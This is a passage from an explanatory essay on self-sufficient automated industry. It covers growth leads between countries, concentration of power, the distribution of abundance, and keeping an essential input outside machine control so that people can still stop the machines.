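The comparison describes a danger but not a rule, since Norway was a democracy before it found oil and remained one. Binder thinks the early investment boom could draw more people into factories, so citizens' bargaining power might also rise before it fell. That would be a good time to secure lasting rights. Later, if people still did 5% of the work, the mechanics who did it could demand a great deal, but everyone else would have little to withhold.

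*Intelligence Curse*, a series of essays on the same worry, proposes giving ordinary people AI that answers to its individual users and tying institutions more closely to human needs. It also recommends protecting the world against AI catastrophes, partly because such threats lead to calls for centralised power. These measures don't depend on industry still needing workers, but people would have to adopt them while they still had influence.

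### What a two-year lead is worth

Binder says that a two-year head start in an economy that doubles every year means four times the production. That figure comes from two doublings, and it assumes that the rivals start at the same size and grow at the same rate. A country that started at a quarter of its rival's size would only match its rival's production with the same head start.

The first two years would also bring much less than a fourfold lead. In Binder's own model of the transition, with realistic delays, energy output would take four to five years to double for the first time, so a two-year head start would at first give about 1.3 to 1.4 times a rival's energy output. Machinery and metals grow faster in that model, so the military lead could be larger.

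Slow adoption matters more for who gains from an industrial explosion than for whether one happens. A country that invents the technology two years before a rival but takes three years longer to deploy it ends up a year behind. Binder calls a few years of delay a rounding error because nobody knows whether human-level AI will arrive in 2030 or 2050, which is reasonable if the question is only whether an explosion will happen.

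With steady growth at the same rate, the leader's advantage stays at a factor of four. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) considers growth that speeds up as an economy gets larger, using the formula

*Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀/(1 − *kY*₀*t*)

where *Y*₀ is a country's starting output and *k* sets the pace. Take *k* = 0.1 and two countries that start with outputs of 2 and 1. After four years they have 10 and about 1.7, so a twofold lead has become sixfold. The formula gives the larger country infinite output in year five, so it can describe only a limited period.

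If other countries trade freely with one another, a country or bloc needs more than half of world output to outgrow the rest of the world. The United States produces about a quarter, so the other three-quarters would form a larger economy and grow faster. Forethought thinks a lead in AI could raise the US share above half, and notes that the United States and its allies together already exceed that share.

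A leading country that cut itself off would lose the inputs it couldn't make. Forethought illustrates this with a threefold fall in output, which it thinks a country might accept. If output then doubled every year, it would recover in about 19 months. But this calculation assumes that losing those inputs reduces output once and doesn't slow growth afterward. If the country couldn't make an essential input, such as lithography machines, its growth would slow, and output might not recover until it learned to make that input.

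Rivals can also copy the technology, which Forethought regards as the strongest objection because most of the world's factories and manual workers are outside the United States. American AI companies would compete to sell their systems to, say, German manufacturers, which would then build the new robots in Germany. Stopping such sales would take a large government effort and cost the companies a lot of money. A commenter on the essay's LessWrong copy, *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, replied that leaks would stop once AI systems did the research and no human knew the secrets. The commenter thought even a small nation could then outgrow the world if it had a big enough head start and nobody attacked it or imposed a very strong embargo.

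Those are big caveats. Forethought's analysis deliberately excludes military intervention, but a country that saw a rival pulling ahead might use force. Nuclear weapons could also let a state with a quarter of its rival's output deter an attack.

Binder thinks regulation will also slow deployment but can't stop it, because an automated economy could be built almost anywhere and would move to wherever the rules were loosest. In his interview with Moorhouse, he also argues that competition makes it hard for countries to keep choosing slow growth. But the claim that such an economy could be built almost anywhere applies to the closed economy in his calculations. A real country would have to import some of the essential equipment, and the few governments that host the suppliers could block the exports.

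### Which countries might lead

Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) argue in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* that what self-sufficient machines would change for human power and safety depends on how much of its own production AI must take over before its progress speeds up dramatically.

| What AI has to automate | Who would control the process | Countries most likely to be involved | Concentration of power |
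|---|---|---|---|
| AI software research | Owners of existing chips and algorithms | United States | Potentially very high |
| Chip research as well | The same owners, with some influence for chip suppliers | United States, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan, Netherlands | Lower |
| Chip production as well, from mines to factories | Those owners, chip suppliers and many other industries | All of these, plus China, the Gulf states and many others | Lowest |

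Power is most widely spread in the last row because no single country has all the necessary industries. If one country achieved closure within its borders, it would no longer need the others, and much of that spread would disappear.

Davidson and colleagues think authoritarian countries might have an advantage in expanding industry, because they can loosen regulations and hold down consumption to invest more. In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill discuss whether such countries could lose the race to human-level AI but win the industrial one. They suggest that having twice a rival's GDP could be equivalent to a 30-year technological lead, enough for military dominance. Countries have recently taken roughly 30 years to double their output, but a country with twice its rival's output need not be 30 years ahead in technology if the rival can copy its advances.

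Some historical evidence supports the authoritarian advantage. *Regimes and industrialization*, a study using 200 years of data, argues that autocrats have stronger incentives and better tools for building heavy industry quickly. However, *The Personalist Penalty* (Blattman, Gehlbach and Yu, 2025) associates slower growth with autocracies in which one person or a small elite holds power. If automation freed rulers from needing anyone's support, it might push more autocracies toward this kind of rule.

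A single company could in principle outgrow the rest of the world too. Forethought imagines a firm with $1 trillion of physical capital that doubles every month. After nine months it would have $512 trillion, more than the roughly $400 trillion owned by everyone else. If its capital doubled only once a year, it would have $1.7 trillion after the same nine months. Forethought thinks this outcome is unlikely but surprisingly plausible, since rapid progress in AI software might come first and greatly shorten the doubling time.

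### Plenty, and who gets it

The same machines could make people much richer. Forethought says cheap physical labour could help end hunger and disease, and give everyone the comfort that only the very rich have now. Binder estimates that bringing everyone up to the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, and that this would be possible within about a decade of full automation.

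His timing is consistent with his growth figures. Increasing today's output tenfold would take a little over three doublings, or roughly nine years if the economy reinvested half of what it made. But those figures are for the United States, and half of the output would still go into new machines.

A self-sufficient industry could produce enough to support everyone, but poor countries might not get a share. The Argument's *We may miss the sweatshops* says there is little precedent for large, lasting transfers from rich countries to poor ones. Poor countries have mostly grown by selling goods made with cheap labour, and they could no longer do this if machines were cheaper still. A self-sufficient industry also wouldn't need to trade with them.

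### Keeping one input outside

People could try to preserve their influence by keeping machine industry from becoming fully closed. Ellery's lunar factory would need salt from Earth, and Freitas and Merkle favoured broadcasting instructions that operators could cut off. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* proposes spreading data centres and essential parts of the chip supply chain across democratic countries to prevent an extreme concentration of power.

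Withholding photoresist would be a better safeguard against a system already in operation than withholding salt or lithography machines, because withholding either of those inputs would mainly limit growth.

How easily people could stop the machines also depends on how countries divide the work. If five countries each make a different essential part, any one of them can stop production, but if all five make the same part, they must all agree to stop selling it. The first arrangement makes the machines easier to stop, but it also lets one government demand concessions from the others by withholding its part. Carmakers waiting for Chinese magnets face a similar dependence on a single country.

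Such an arrangement might not last. The owners of an automated industry would see the missing input as a cost and a risk, and would pay engineers to find a substitute. AI systems could help with the search. Export controls have already given China a strong reason to develop its own lithography machines. A country that deliberately kept its industry dependent might also fall behind one that didn't, and Binder expects the same competitive pressure to undermine regulation. If the machines needed only a little of the input, a modest stockpile could keep them running for decades.

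People would also have to be willing to use the safeguard. By the time it was needed, they might rely on the machines for food, electricity and medicine, so cutting off a vital input would hurt them too. The threat would be believable only if people could still run enough industry without the machines to get through the stoppage. They would have to keep training workers for jobs that machines do better and maintaining plants that look uneconomic, possibly for decades in which nothing goes wrong.
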